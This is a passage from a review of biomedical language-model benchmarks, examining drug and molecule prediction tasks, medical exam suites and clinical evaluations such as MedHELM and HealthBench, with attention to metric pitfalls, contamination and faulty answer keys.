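| Qwen 2.5 72B | 34.9 → 31.4 | 43.3 → 58.3 | 44.8 → 87.9 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 22.1 → 29.1 | 33.3 → 58.3 | 58.6 → 86.2 |

The antibacterial results look like the best of the three, with every model scoring above 84% when given five examples. Bio-benchmark calls this task drug design, but the model only predicts whether a given molecule is potent against *A. baumannii*, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics.

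Two of the scores suggest a less impressive explanation. Llama 3.1 70B got 7 of the 58 molecules right without examples, and Qwen 2.5 72B got 51 right with five examples. These add up to 58, as they would if Llama had answered "potent" every time and Qwen "not potent" every time. In that case, 51 of the molecules aren't potent, and always answering "not potent" scores 87.9%. This is an inference, because Jiang and colleagues don't report how many molecules have each label or where the molecules came from.

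Bio-benchmark's molecules probably come from *Generative AI for Synthesizable Antibiotic Design* (Swanson, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which describes SyntheMol, a program that designs new antibiotics. A chemical supplier managed to make 58 of its designs, the researchers tested them on *A. baumannii*, and six proved potent. If these are the same molecules, always answering "not potent" would be right for 52 of them, or 89.7%. Llama and Qwen would then each be one molecule away from that score. With five examples, the six models got between 49 and 53 molecules right, and only Mistral Large 2 beat the constant answer. The examples may have taught the models little beyond which answer is more common.

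The SyntheMol experiment would also make this a strange exam question, because none of the 58 molecules worked alone. Six became potent when Swanson and colleagues added a second compound that helps molecules through the bacterium's double cell wall. Unless the question mentions that compound, a chemist could reasonably answer "not potent" for all 58. The items would also be hard because the language model would have to find the few real antibiotics among molecules that the researchers had already chosen for their high scores from specialised predictors.

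Accuracy is a poor metric when active molecules are rare. Swanson and colleagues trained their predictors on 13,524 molecules, of which only 470 were active, so answering "inactive" every time would be right for 96.5% of them. They therefore reported the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which is the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen active molecule a higher score than a randomly chosen inactive one. Random guesses and constant answers score 0.5 whatever the balance of the labels, and a perfect ordering scores 1. The predictors scored 0.80 to 0.84. On the area under the precision-recall curve, a stricter measure when positives are rare, they scored 0.35 to 0.40, while guessing would score about 0.035, the share of active molecules.

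Accuracy can rank a useful model below a useless one. Suppose 6 of 58 molecules are potent, and a model picks out 12 molecules, including four of the six. It is right about those four and 44 of the molecules it didn't pick, so its accuracy is 48/58 = 82.8%, seven points below that of a model that labels every molecule "not potent". But a laboratory that tested only the 12 would find that one in three is potent, compared with about one in ten in the full set.

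### Interactions

The drug-drug task has 86 items and 86 types of interaction. If each type appears once, giving the same answer every time scores about 1.2%, the same as random guessing. GPT-4o got 40 items right (46.5%) without examples, which therefore shows real knowledge of pharmacology, even though the score looks much worse than the antibacterial scores.

Solved examples didn't help here. The average stayed between 29% and 30%, and GPT-4o dropped from 40 correct answers to 29. Five examples can show at most five of the 86 types, so they usually can't include the correct one. Accuracy also gives no credit for a near miss. If one type is "slower breakdown of the drug" and another is "higher level of the drug in the blood", a model that confuses them gets no points, although the first usually causes the second.

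In the drug-target task, the model must answer 1 if a drug binds a protein and 0 if it doesn't. The six models averaged 37% without examples and 62% with five, though the paper's text swaps these two averages. On 60 balanced items, random guessing would score between 37% and 63% about 95% of the time. Only GPT-4o and InternLM scored above that range. Mistral's 10% without examples is too low to be chance. Many of its replies probably contained no readable 1 or 0, though a strong preference for one answer could have the same effect if the labels were unbalanced, and the paper doesn't give their balance here either.

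BioMol-LLM-Bench has a similar drug-drug task with 170 items from DrugBank, a database of drugs. The model describes the interaction in words, and Xu and colleagues score the text with METEOR, which measures how closely its words match a reference answer. If the reference is "The metabolism of drug A can be increased when combined with drug B" and the model writes "decreased" instead of "increased", 12 of the 13 words match. METEOR gives this answer about 0.92 out of 1, although its medical meaning is the opposite.

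A third kind of interaction is synergy, in which two drugs together do more than either does alone. In *DrugPlayGround*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.1 directly for the probability that two drugs are synergistic. Probabilities can be used to rank the drug pairs, so the team could calculate the area under the ROC curve. GPT-5.1 did worse than small predictors that the team trained on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that language models produced from a description of each drug.

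### Turning drug datasets into prompts

Much of the data for property prediction comes from the Therapeutics Data Commons, a public collection that covers drug development from finding a target to approving a clinical trial. In *TxGemma*, Wang, Schmidgall and colleagues (2025) turned 66 datasets from the collection into prompts and used them to fine-tune Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

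Each data point became a text with four parts. For the question of whether a molecule can pass from the blood into the brain, the parts are:

- an instruction that briefly describes the task;
- two or three sentences of context, here about the blood-brain barrier;
- the question, with the molecule written in SMILES;
- the answer, (A) or (B).

Questions in other datasets also include protein sequences, or the name of a disease or cell line. For numeric answers, the team divided the range of values into bins and trained the model to write the bin number. With 100 equal bins from −10 to 0, for example, a value of −3.2 becomes 68. If the task is to write a molecule, the answer is a SMILES string.

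The conversion produced about 7.1 million training examples and 1.9 million test examples. In training, 70% of the prompts contained no solved examples and the rest contained one to ten. Every test prompt contained ten, and for small molecules these were the ones most similar to the molecule in question. They help the model a lot because similar molecules often behave alike, so averaging the ten known answers would be a natural and demanding baseline.

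For numeric answers, TxGemma's metrics include the mean absolute error, the average distance between prediction and measurement. Suppose three molecules have measured solubilities of −2.0, −4.5 and −3.0 on a logarithmic scale, and a model predicts −2.5, −3.0 and −3.2. The errors are 0.5, 1.5 and 0.2, so the mean absolute error is 0.73. Predicting the average measured value, −3.17, for all three would give 0.89. The model is only slightly better than a constant answer, but you can't tell this from the 0.73 alone. Root mean square error, another common metric, is the square root of the average squared error. It gives large misses more weight and is 0.92 here.

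The 27-billion-parameter TxGemma beat or came close to the best specialised model on 50 of the 66 tasks, and beat it on 26. The specialised models' results came from public leaderboards and earlier papers. The comparison shows that a language model can learn these tasks from millions of examples, but not how well a general model would do without that training. Many drug datasets contain only a few hundred or a few thousand measurements. On such data, a simple statistical model that uses a list of a molecule's chemical features can perform about as well as much larger systems.

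### Keeping the test apart from the training data

For a model trained on a dataset, a high score means more if the test molecules differ from the training molecules. Wang and colleagues mostly followed the splits that the Therapeutics Data Commons recommends:

- A random split assigns items by chance. Chemists often make dozens of variants of one molecule, so a test molecule may differ from a training molecule by a single atom.
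- A scaffold split groups molecules by their core ring structure and puts each group entirely in training or entirely in the test. The model then has to predict the behaviour of unfamiliar cores.
- A cold-start split is for pairs, such as a drug and a protein. It keeps some drugs or proteins out of training altogether, so a model can't score well just by remembering that a certain drug binds almost everything.
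- A combination split keeps whole combinations of drugs out of training, even if each drug appears there with other partners.
- A temporal split trains on older data and tests on newer data, which is closest to how a drug company would use the model.

A model's score usually falls as the train-test split gets stricter, so two results on the same dataset are comparable only if they use the same split.

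These splits are much less useful for testing general models such as GPT-4o. Developers train these models on huge collections of public text, and outsiders can't check whether a test molecule and its answer were included. A scaffold split doesn't help if the model was trained on the whole dataset. Testing on data newer than the model still works, and Mungall and Joachimiak did this with recent protein structures.

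### Numbers and invalid answers in BioMol-LLM-Bench

BioMol-LLM-Bench tests general models on many of the same public datasets. Xu and colleagues sorted its 26 tasks into four levels by what the model has to read.

| Level | Input | Tasks | Items | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Text only | 1 | 226 | Science exam questions |
| L1 | One small molecule | 10 | 1,510 | Solubility, toxicity, reaction products |
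| L2 | One protein | 10 | 1,679 | Melting point, effect of a mutation |
| L3 | Two or more molecules | 5 | 740 | Protein-protein, drug-drug and antibody-antigen interactions |

Eight of the tasks require a category and are scored by accuracy, eleven require a number and are scored by root mean square error, and seven require generated text or a sequence and are scored by similarity to a reference. The 13 models date from 2024 and 2025, and most are small and open. The largest is DeepSeek-V3.1, with 685 billion parameters. The others include GPT-5 mini and two models fine-tuned for science, NatureLM-8x7B and the 9-billion-parameter chat version of TxGemma. The prompts contained no solved examples.

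The models did best on classification tasks, especially those on toxicity, passage into the brain and the text-only questions. They did worse on relations between two proteins. The larger models were usually near the top, but NatureLM scored zero on some tasks that its fine-tuning hadn't covered.

The models were much weaker when the answer was a number. All of them did badly at predicting thermodynamic properties of molecules and the effects of mutations on proteins. Llama 3.1 8B and TxGemma produced no usable number on any of the eleven tasks, so the paper leaves them out of the error comparison. TxGemma may have failed partly because it was trained to write bins instead of measured values.

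An unusable answer counts as wrong in an accuracy score, but it has no obvious value in an average error. If the scorer skips unusable answers, a model that answers only the easy questions can look better than one that attempts them all. Xu and colleagues therefore report output validity next to the score. Most models had high validity, but GPT-oss-20B often broke the required format on complicated tasks.

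The wording of the question also affects scores on numerical tasks. The free-energy prompt asks for a floating-point number but doesn't name a unit. Ethanol's value is −5.0 kilocalories per mole, or −20.9 kilojoules per mole. A model that gave the right value in kilojoules would be off by almost 16, a large error when many of the true values are single digits.

Reasoning aloud did not reliably fix these problems. Xu and colleagues show part of a reply from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. The model was asked for the free energy of `c1ccc2c(c1)C(=O)c3cccc(c3C2=O)N`, an aminoanthraquinone with three fused six-membered rings. It correctly identified two ketone groups and an amine, but then compared the molecule to acetanilide, which has one ring and no ketone, and suggested a beta-lactam, which is built around a four-membered ring. Although the reply sounds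 like chemistry, the model had misread the molecule before it got to the number.

NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 ranked first overall with only nine billion parameters. Xu and colleagues credit its architecture, which combines the usual attention mechanism with Mamba, a method designed for long sequences. But it was the only model of that kind in the test, so differences in training could explain its success just as well.

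### The gain from tools

Xu and colleagues also let DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.1 8B call specialised prediction software on four tasks: solubility, free energy in water, passage into the brain and toxicity. Each model had to choose the right function and pass the molecule to it correctly. Tools improved the results on all four tasks. The gains were larger on the two numeric tasks, where the errors without tools were extreme, than on the two classification tasks.

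With tools, the two models did about equally well, each ahead on two tasks, although DeepSeek-V3.1 has more than 50 times as many parameters. The scores evidently depended mostly on the software. Its advantage may also be partly artificial, because it had probably seen some of the test molecules and their answers during training. Two of its outputs are named after AqSolDB and FreeSolv, the public datasets that supply the benchmark's solubility and free-energy questions. The paper describes no check for overlap between the software's training data and the test questions.

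### Writing a molecule

In BioMol-LLM-Bench's chemistry tasks, the model reads the starting materials of a reaction and writes the product, or reads the product and writes the starting materials. Comparing its answer with the reference letter by letter could mark a correct answer wrong, because one molecule has many valid SMILES strings. Ethanol, for instance, is both CCO and OCC. Software can convert both strings to a standard form and check for an exact match, or measure how similar the two molecules are.

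To measure similarity, the software turns each molecule into a fingerprint, a list of ones and zeros that records which small substructures are present. It then usually divides the number of substructures the two molecules share by the number found in at least one of them. If the reference molecule has 40 substructures, the answer has 35 and they share 25, the similarity is 25 / (40 + 35 − 25) = 0.50.

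This gives partial credit for a nearly correct molecule, but it also rewards copying. Most reactions change only part of a molecule, so a model that repeats the largest starting material as its answer would often get a fair score without predicting any chemical change. TxGemma's reaction test is stricter, scoring the predicted starting materials 1 if they match the true set exactly and 0 otherwise.

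TxGemma's chat version was clearly the best of the 13 models at predicting products, as might be expected of a model trained on drug data. Working backwards from products to reactants was harder. The Qwen3 models did best but were still mediocre, and five models, including NatureLM and DeepSeek's reasoning version of Qwen, produced no valid molecules. The plain Qwen3 model of the same size did better than DeepSeek's version, although reasoning is supposed to help with multi-step problems.

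Drug chemistry problems rarely have a single right answer, so newer tests set a goal and let the model work towards it. *SMDD-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 502 multi-step molecule-design tasks for AI agents. Each task is guaranteed to have a solution, so no failure is due to an impossible task.

### Describing a drug in words

Other tests require models to describe drugs. In DrugPlayGround, five models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3, described 862 drugs. Liu and colleagues compared the texts with reference descriptions from a large database, MolTextNet, using BERTScore, ROUGE and BLEU, which measure similarity of meaning or wording. GPT-4o scored highest. Its style may have helped, because GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family, wrote the reference descriptions.

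All five models scored much lower when the prompt asked them to reason step by step. The reference is a plain description, so every sentence of reasoning in a reply lowers its overlap with the reference, even if the facts are right. But the step-by-step replies also contained the most invented statements and were the most likely to break off early. The score combines these effects, so it can't show how much of the drop comes from real errors.

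A high score can also hide a serious mistake, because one wrong number barely changes the similarity score of a long description. The best setup, GPT-4o with a specialised prompt and the lowest randomness setting, gave the molecular weight of Cbz-Arg-Leu-Sta-NHcHex as 701.95 in one description, but the reference gives 659.87. The difference, 42.08, is exactly the weight of three CH₂ groups, so the model may have miscounted the carbons. Ordinary chemistry software can calculate the weight from the SMILES string, so a separate check of the numbers would catch this error.

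## What do medical exam questions still measure?

Medical exams are easier to score than proteins or molecules because every question comes with an official answer, usually a single letter. Most medical suites therefore include exam questions, and they reuse the same few collections:

- MedQA has questions from licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The name alone usually means the US part, whose test set has 1,273 four-option questions, most of them about a patient.
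- MedMCQA comes from Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training. Its questions are shorter and usually test a single fact. The official test answers are secret, so researchers mostly use a separate set of 4,183 questions, or a sample of it.
- HeadQA comes from Spanish exams for specialist training posts in health care.
- CMExam has 68,119 questions from Chinese licensing exams.
- CMB has 280,839 Chinese questions for physicians, nurses, technicians, pharmacists and students. Its test set takes 400 from each of 28 kinds of exam.

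Answers are scored by exact match. *CMB* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a program to find the chosen letters in each reply and gives a point only if they match the answer key. Some CMB questions have several correct options, so if the key is A, B and D, the answer "A and B" earns nothing. With five options and an unknown number of correct ones, there are 31 possible answers, so a random guess is right about 3% of the time, compared with 25% on MedQA.

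*MedBench* has a stricter rule and gives credit only if the model picks the right answer under every rotation of the options. Random guessing has a 1 in 256 chance of earning credit on a four-option question. GPT-3.5 scored 23.3% on the safety and ethics questions, which is well above chance under this rule but would be close to chance under ordinary scoring.

### Rising scores

*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 14 models in September 2026 and listed their scores alongside older results. The table also includes PubMedQA, a set of yes-no-maybe questions about research abstracts that often appears with the exams. All values are percentages.

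| Year | Model or group | MedQA (US) | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Best fine-tuned models | 50.3 | 52.9 | 78.2 |
| 2022 | Codex, five examples | 60.2 | 59.7 | 78.2 |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 86.1 | 73.7 | 81.2 |
| 2026 | Qwen 3.7 Plus | 94.7 | 83.8 | 81.6 |
| | Human pass mark | 60 | 50 | – |
| | Human experts | 87 | 90 | 78 |

GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 95.6% on MedQA in *Auditing frontier general-purpose large language models in biomedical tasks* (Hou, Zhan and colleagues, 2026). The highest score on the full US test set in October 2026 was 96.9%, by GPT-6.1 Sol at a low reasoning setting, according to *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026). Bedi and colleagues give a higher MedQA score of about 99%. More elaborate prompting or a smaller sample of questions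 could explain the difference.

GPT-6.1 Sol missed only 40 of MedQA's 1,273 questions. Its score has a margin of error of about one percentage point, so MedQA can no longer rank the best models. The other two sets are less saturated. The best MedMCQA score is still six points below that of human experts, and PubMedQA scores have barely moved since 2023.

Many questions also don't distinguish between models. Nananukul and Kejriwal compared twelve main models on 3,076 questions. All twelve answered the same 47.1% of the questions correctly, and none got a further 3.5% right.

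### OpenMedEval

*OpenMedEval* (Bi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), one of the largest exam suites, covers only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It tested 172 models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters on 326,100 questions from 93 datasets. All but 453 of the questions are in Chinese. Most come from the exams that Chinese doctors take to move up in grade, from the basic licence to chief physician. Another 8,330 ask whether a health claim is true.

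Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, took the top ten places. DeepSeek-R1-70B came first with an average of 81.8%. The DeepSeek-R1 models averaged 68.9%, compared with 42.1% for Qwen2.5 and 35.1% for Llama. These averages mix models of very different sizes, but the comparison is fairer than that suggests because DeepSeek made its smaller R1 models by retraining Llama and Qwen models on reasoning generated by its largest R1 model.

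The largest R1, with 671 billion parameters, averaged only 76.0%. It scored 13 points lower than the 70B version on the chief-physician exams but nearly four points higher on the licensing exams. Bi and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture and training may be responsible. The limit on reply length may also have contributed, because any reply cut off at 2,048 tokens before it reached an answer counted as wrong. The team didn't record how often this happened.

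The English results need more caution because the models probably didn't all answer the same US licensing exam questions. The published scores suggest that the 453 English questions consist of 374 from that exam and 79 on kidney disease. But no whole number of correct answers out of 374 gives the 97.5% reported for GPT-OSS-120B or the 97.0% reported for DeepSeek-R1-671B. Both scores are possible with 200 questions. Of the ten leading models, five have scores that fit 200 questions and five have scores that fit 374, and the first five all rank above the others. Nananukul and Kejriwal measured 90.6% for GPT-OSS-120B on the full MedQA test set.

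Bi and colleagues warn that none of these scores shows that a model is ready for clinical use. Exam questions supply all the necessary information and have one right answer, whereas doctors often have to act on incomplete information.

### Faulty answer keys

Some official answers are wrong. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of a question about which cranial nerve is associated with chewing. The answer key lists the ninth, but the correct answer is the fifth.

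It is hard to tell how common errors in the answer key are. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), two clinicians answered 319 MedQA questions, 80% of which GPT-4 had answered differently from the key. On 97 of the questions (30%), neither clinician chose the official answer. This share can't be taken as MedQA's overall error rate, because the questions were unusually hard, the clinicians had trained in Britain rather than the United States, and they could see GPT-4's answers.

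*Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024) describes a recheck of MedQA in which US primary care doctors answered each question without the answer key, then saw the official answer and said whether they had changed their minds. A doctor who had forgotten a fact would usually accept the correction, so continued disagreement is better evidence of a faulty key than a first answer that doesn't match it.

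Some questions may also be missing images. Freyer and colleagues flagged 108 MedQA questions that may refer to an image the dataset doesn't include, but GPT-6.1 Sol answered 104 of them correctly. Either the images weren't necessary or the model had been trained on the questions.

Even a few errors in the answer key matter when scores are this high. If the key were wrong on 2% of MedQA's 1,273 questions (about 25), a model that answered every question correctly would score 98%. A model could score higher only by matching some of the key's wrong answers, which would suggest that it had seen the key in training.

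Hou and colleagues asked four medical experts to review questions from nine sets that GPT-5 or GPT-4o had apparently got wrong. The experts found outdated medical standards, questions with more than one defensible answer, formats too simple for the subject and labelling errors. In one set, GPT-5 was marked wrong for answering "adult PFAPA syndrome" because the answer key was "PFAPA syndrome", a fever disorder. Hou and colleagues attribute a substantial fraction of the apparent errors to such problems but give no count. The experts also classed 62.4% of GPT-5's errors as faults in reasoning, so faulty answer keys probably don't explain most of them.

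### Have the models seen the questions?

MedQA and MedMCQA have been online for years, and developers rarely publish their training data, so it is hard to tell whether a model has trained on the questions. Wang and colleagues suspected this kind of contamination in 2023, when the small model Yi-6B scored 65.9% on CMB, higher than GPT-4's 59.5%.

Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for contamination by showing models only the answer options and asking them to write the question. The best models produced a matching question about a quarter of the time, and the weakest 9.3% of the time. Each model was also more accurate on the questions it could reconstruct, by 7.4 points on average. But a model can sometimes work out the question from the options. For example, four antibiotics suggest a question about an infection. Some questions may also be easier both to answer and to reconstruct.

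For every model, most questions (56% to 71%) were ones it answered correctly but couldn't reconstruct, so the scores probably don't come mostly from reciting memorised questions. Contamination is still possible, because a model may have learned an answer in training without being able to reproduce the question.

New exams are a better test because models are less likely to have seen the questions. DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025, about two months before Japan's 2026 medical licensing exam. In *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026), the model scored 475 of about 500 points on that exam and 478 on the 2025 one. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) reports a similar result for Spain's medical residency exam, with four open models doing slightly better on the 2025 exam than on older ones. The 2025 exam was probably too recent for them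 to have seen.

Bi and colleagues also found that 157 of 168 models scored higher on licensing exams from 2021–2024 than on those from 2017–2020, which they take as evidence against memorisation. This is weaker evidence, since many of the models came out in 2024 or 2025 and their training data could have included both groups of exams. The newer exams may also have been easier.

### Removing the options

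A multiple-choice question lets a model select an answer that it might not produce without the options. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options from 2,576 questions and had Claude Sonnet 5 grade the free-text answers, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The two models with specialised medical training, MedGemma 4B and 27B, had the largest drops, of 40.0 and 37.6 percentage points.

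Guessing accounts for some of the drop. A model that knew 50.9% of the answers and guessed the rest from four options would score 63.2%. The remaining 19 points probably arise because options let a model with partial knowledge rule out wrong answers, and because some questions make little sense without them. For example, "Which of the following is not a side effect?" has many right answers without the options. The test included such questions, so 50.9% is probably too low an estimate of what the models know.

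Rewording a question can change the score too. *BioPulse-QA* (Bhattarai, Keloth and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from 2024 on questions about new drug labels, trials and guidelines. Paraphrasing the questions affected the scores more than adding typing errors did. However, these weren't exam questions, and the models were given the source text.

### Similar exam scores, different abilities

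Models with nearly the same exam score can behave very differently on other tasks. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 60.3% on MedQA, with Meditron3-8B, a version of it with extra medical training, which scored 63.0%. Both models then answered 920 yes-or-no questions about whether a treatment helps with a health problem. With each question, they saw a document that supported the right answer, one that supported the wrong answer, or both. The study also tested GPT-4o. The table shows accuracy in percent.

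| Documents in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Meditron3-8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9 | 82.4 | 77.5 |
| Correct one | 70.0 | 91.1 | 97.5 |
| Incorrect one | 37.8 | 60.8 | 64.5 |
| Both, correct one first | 59.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Both, correct one last | 54.4 | 79.8 | 81.1 |

With either document in the prompt, Meditron3-8B scored more than 20 points higher than Llama. But the right answer is "no" for 73.5% of the items, so always answering "no" would score nearly as high as the models did without documents. The models also had instructions to answer from the documents, so a model that repeated a document's false claim was doing as instructed.

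Training on exam questions may hurt a model's other skills. Wang and colleagues trained a medical model, DISC-MedLLM, on about 269,000 practice questions from CMB. Its exam score rose only from 39.8% to 40.9%, while GPT-4's grades for its discussion of real patient cases fell from 3.58 to 3.04 out of 5.

The audit by Hou and colleagues shows a similar gap between exams and other work. GPT-5 scored near the ceiling on MedQA but was behind specialised models at finding disease names in research abstracts, with an F1 of 0.69 against 0.91. Its summaries of research papers scored about 0.21 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary, against 0.43 for the best specialised models.

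### Reasons to keep exams

Medical exams are a cheap way to test language models. Nananukul and Kejriwal paid $60.60 to run twelve models on all 3,076 multiple-choice questions, and a program can mark the answers without a human or AI judge.

Medical exam questions cover languages and professions that other tests leave out, and official pass marks make it easy to compare models with people. *JMed48k* (2026) draws on Japanese exams for eleven health professions, including midwives and laboratory technologists, and includes the official pass mark for each year. Such exams still distinguish weaker models from stronger ones. In *KorMedMCQA-V* (2026), all five commercial models passed the 2022 Korean medical licensing exam under its official rules, but only one of nine specialised medical models did.

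Because every answer is clearly right or wrong, exams can also show whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The four models tested on the Spanish residency exam were on average 91% to 99% confident in their answers but got 62% to 76% right. Freyer and colleagues tested this in 13 "decision models", which return a choice and its probability instead of text. Among answers given a probability of at least 90%, JEV got 1.7% wrong and Solar Decide Flash got 12.8% wrong.

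## How are clinical work and conversations with patients tested?

Unlike an exam, clinical work may require a doctor to find one fact in years of records, write up a visit or answer a worried patient. MedHELM covers such work more broadly than the other suites described so far.

### MedHELM's list of clinical tasks

MedHELM groups its 121 tasks into 22 subcategories, and those into five categories. For example, checking for drug interactions is a task in the subcategory "planning treatments", which is part of the category "clinical decision support".

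Bedi and colleagues also had their 29 clinicians, from 14 specialties, sort the draft's subcategories into categories. The clinicians put 96.7% of them in the intended category, which mainly shows that the labels are clear. On average, they rated the list's coverage of routine work 4.21 out of 5. Coverage is harder to judge from this group, because 26 of the 29 worked at Stanford and may not have noticed if the list left out tasks that are common in small clinics or in other countries.

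Besides its 14 private benchmarks, the suite has 14 public ones and seven that require permission.

### One suite, several scoring rules

One of MedHELM's 22 fixed-answer benchmarks tests billing. The model reads a hospital note and lists its ICD-10 codes, the standard codes for diagnoses. The metric is micro-F1, which pools the codes from all notes before calculating F1, so notes with many codes count more. Suppose one note has four correct codes and another has ten, and the model lists five codes for each, three of them right. In total, 6 of the 10 listed codes are right and the model found 6 of the 14 correct ones, so the F1 is 0.50. Averaging the two notes' separate scores (0.67 and 0.40) would give 0.53. A wrong code gets no credit even if it is close to the correct one, such as the code for bacterial pneumonia instead of the one for pneumonia of unknown cause.

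In EHRSQL, the model turns a question about patient records into a database query. The scoring program runs the query and compares the result with the correct one, so two queries written differently can both be marked correct. A wrong query can also pass by luck. For example, if the question is how many patients received warfarin, a query that counts warfarin prescriptions gives the right number whenever each of those patients had exactly one.

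MedCalc-Bench asks models to calculate a medical value from a patient note. Some answers must match exactly, such as a bleeding-risk score that counts risk factors, while others only need to fall within a tolerance. For a 60-year-old man who weighs 72 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.0 mg/dL, a standard formula estimates kidney function as (140 − 60) × 72 / (72 × 1.0) = 80 mL/min, so a 5% tolerance would accept any answer from 76 to 84. A model that mistakenly applied the formula's correction for women would answer 68 and fail.

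Three language models rate each free-text answer from 1 to 5, separately for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the score is the average of the nine ratings. On a small sample, their ratings agreed with clinicians' ratings about as well as clinicians' ratings agreed with each other.

### Results by category

Bedi and colleagues tested nine models released between May 2024 and February 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the range of their average scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The free-text counts are inferred from the benchmark descriptions.

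| Category | Benchmarks | Of these, free text | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient communication and education | 8 | 5 | Write instructions for after a procedure | 0.76–0.89 |
| Clinical note generation | 6 | 6 | Turn a conversation into a clinical note | 0.74–0.85 |
| Medical research assistance | 6 | 0 | Decide whether a patient qualifies for a trial | 0.65–0.75 |
| Clinical decision support | 10 | 2 | Find an error in a medical text | 0.61–0.76 |
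| Administration and workflow | 5 | 0 | Assign billing codes | 0.53–0.63 |

Bedi and colleagues suggest that models scored low on administration because they had seen little such data in training. The scoring rules could also explain part of the gap, since the two highest-scoring categories rely most on the jury. An answer that every judge rates 4 out of 5 becomes 0.75 or 0.80, depending on how the scale is converted, while a billing answer with half its codes right gets about 0.50. The scores therefore don't show that models write notes better than they assign codes.

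Comparisons within a category are safer than comparisons across categories. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest in patient communication, at 0.89, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, scored highest in decision support, at 0.76.

The nine models are now old. Bedi and colleagues keep a public leaderboard, but updating it is expensive. They estimated that running nine models on the whole suite cost up to $11,739, and that the jury accounted for about 60% of that.

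### When the model has to act

MedHELM mostly tests whether a model can produce a text or a label. In *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025) distinguish four levels of use: explaining, reorganising records, recommending, and acting under supervision. They place MedHELM at the recommending level.

*InclusionMed* includes newer tests that require models to act, with results for 22 models from 2026. One test, CHI-Bench, has 75 cases from US health care administration, such as getting an insurer to approve a treatment in advance. The model works through a handbook, uses software tools and must leave the correct records. A run succeeds only if it passes both the automatic checks and the rubric. The best models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded in 25.3% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 16.0%.

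GPT-6 Astra did far better at answering questions about similar work, scoring 91.2 out of 100 on the health services and management questions of HealthBench Professional, a set of clinicians' conversations with a chatbot. This was its best result among the benchmark's five kinds of clinical work. The two scores aren't directly comparable because HealthBench Professional gives partial credit, but a model that explains a procedure well may still fail to carry it out.

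The all-or-nothing rule also lowers the scores. In PhysicianBench, models retrieve information and enter orders in a simulated patient record, and a case counts only if the model passes all of its checkpoints. The benchmark has 100 cases with 670 checkpoints in total. The ten best models in *InclusionMed* together failed 912 of 6,700 checkpoints, or about 14%. If failures were independent and every case had the average 6.7 checkpoints, a model with that failure rate would complete about 38% of the cases.

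Checkpoints that tested clinical reasoning were the most common kind and made up just over half of the failures. But the models had the highest failure rate on checkpoints that tested carrying out actions, with a median of 17.4%.

### Patient cases in Bio-benchmark

Bio-benchmark has three tasks based on patient cases. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among its six models from 2024.

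| Task | Items | The model writes | Metric | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentClinic | 214 | A diagnosis | Accuracy | 61–82% | 62–81% |
| CMB-Clinic | 74 | Answers about a case | Grades from a GPT model | 81–99% | 77–98% |
| IMCS-MRG | 200 | A medical report | ROUGE-L | 62–69% | 0–70% |

AgentClinic simulates a clinic in which a model has to question a patient and order tests. In Bio-benchmark, Jiang and colleagues put each case's history, examination findings and test results into a single prompt, so the model doesn't have to decide what to ask or which tests to order. GPT-4o diagnosed 176 of the 214 cases correctly without examples and 133 with five. Jiang and colleagues attribute a smaller drop on CMB-Clinic to distraction by the example cases, which may also explain the drop here.

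CMB-Clinic contains questions about written cases. A GPT model grades the answers for fluency, relevance, completeness and medical proficiency. Qwen 2.5 72B scored 98.6%, so better models can score only slightly higher. Fluency probably inflates the scores, because all six models write smoothly even when their medicine is wrong. The case descriptions are also complete from the start, so the model isn't told whether a treatment worked and never has to change its plan.

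In IMCS-MRG, the model reads a conversation between doctor and patient and writes a report, which ROUGE-L compares with a reference. The doctor has already chosen the questions, so the task doesn't test whether the model can choose them. As with the drug descriptions, a wrong dose or a missing "no" barely lowers the score. Some of the overlap may come from standard headings, because the prompt prescribes the report's format. InternLM 2.5 20B fell from 62.8% to exactly 0 when the prompt included examples. Even a bad report would share a few words with the reference, so the replies were probably empty or unreadable.

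### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 conversations between a model and either a member of the public or a health professional. The model being tested writes the next reply, and another language model checks it against criteria that physicians wrote. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for harmful or mistaken content, according to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026). The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

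Bedi and colleagues object that HealthBench's design favours exhaustive, cautious answers. A doctor using an assistant may prefer to get a short answer and then ask a follow-up question. Bedi and colleagues also point out that HealthBench doesn't test structured work such as reviewing orders.

The criteria give longer answers an advantage. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which applied them to Google's AI-written search summaries, counts 41,180 criteria for 3,474 conversations. About 70% describe content that an answer should include, and the rest describe content that it should avoid. A longer answer has more chances to include the desired content, and the extra length loses points only if it adds something harmful or wrong.

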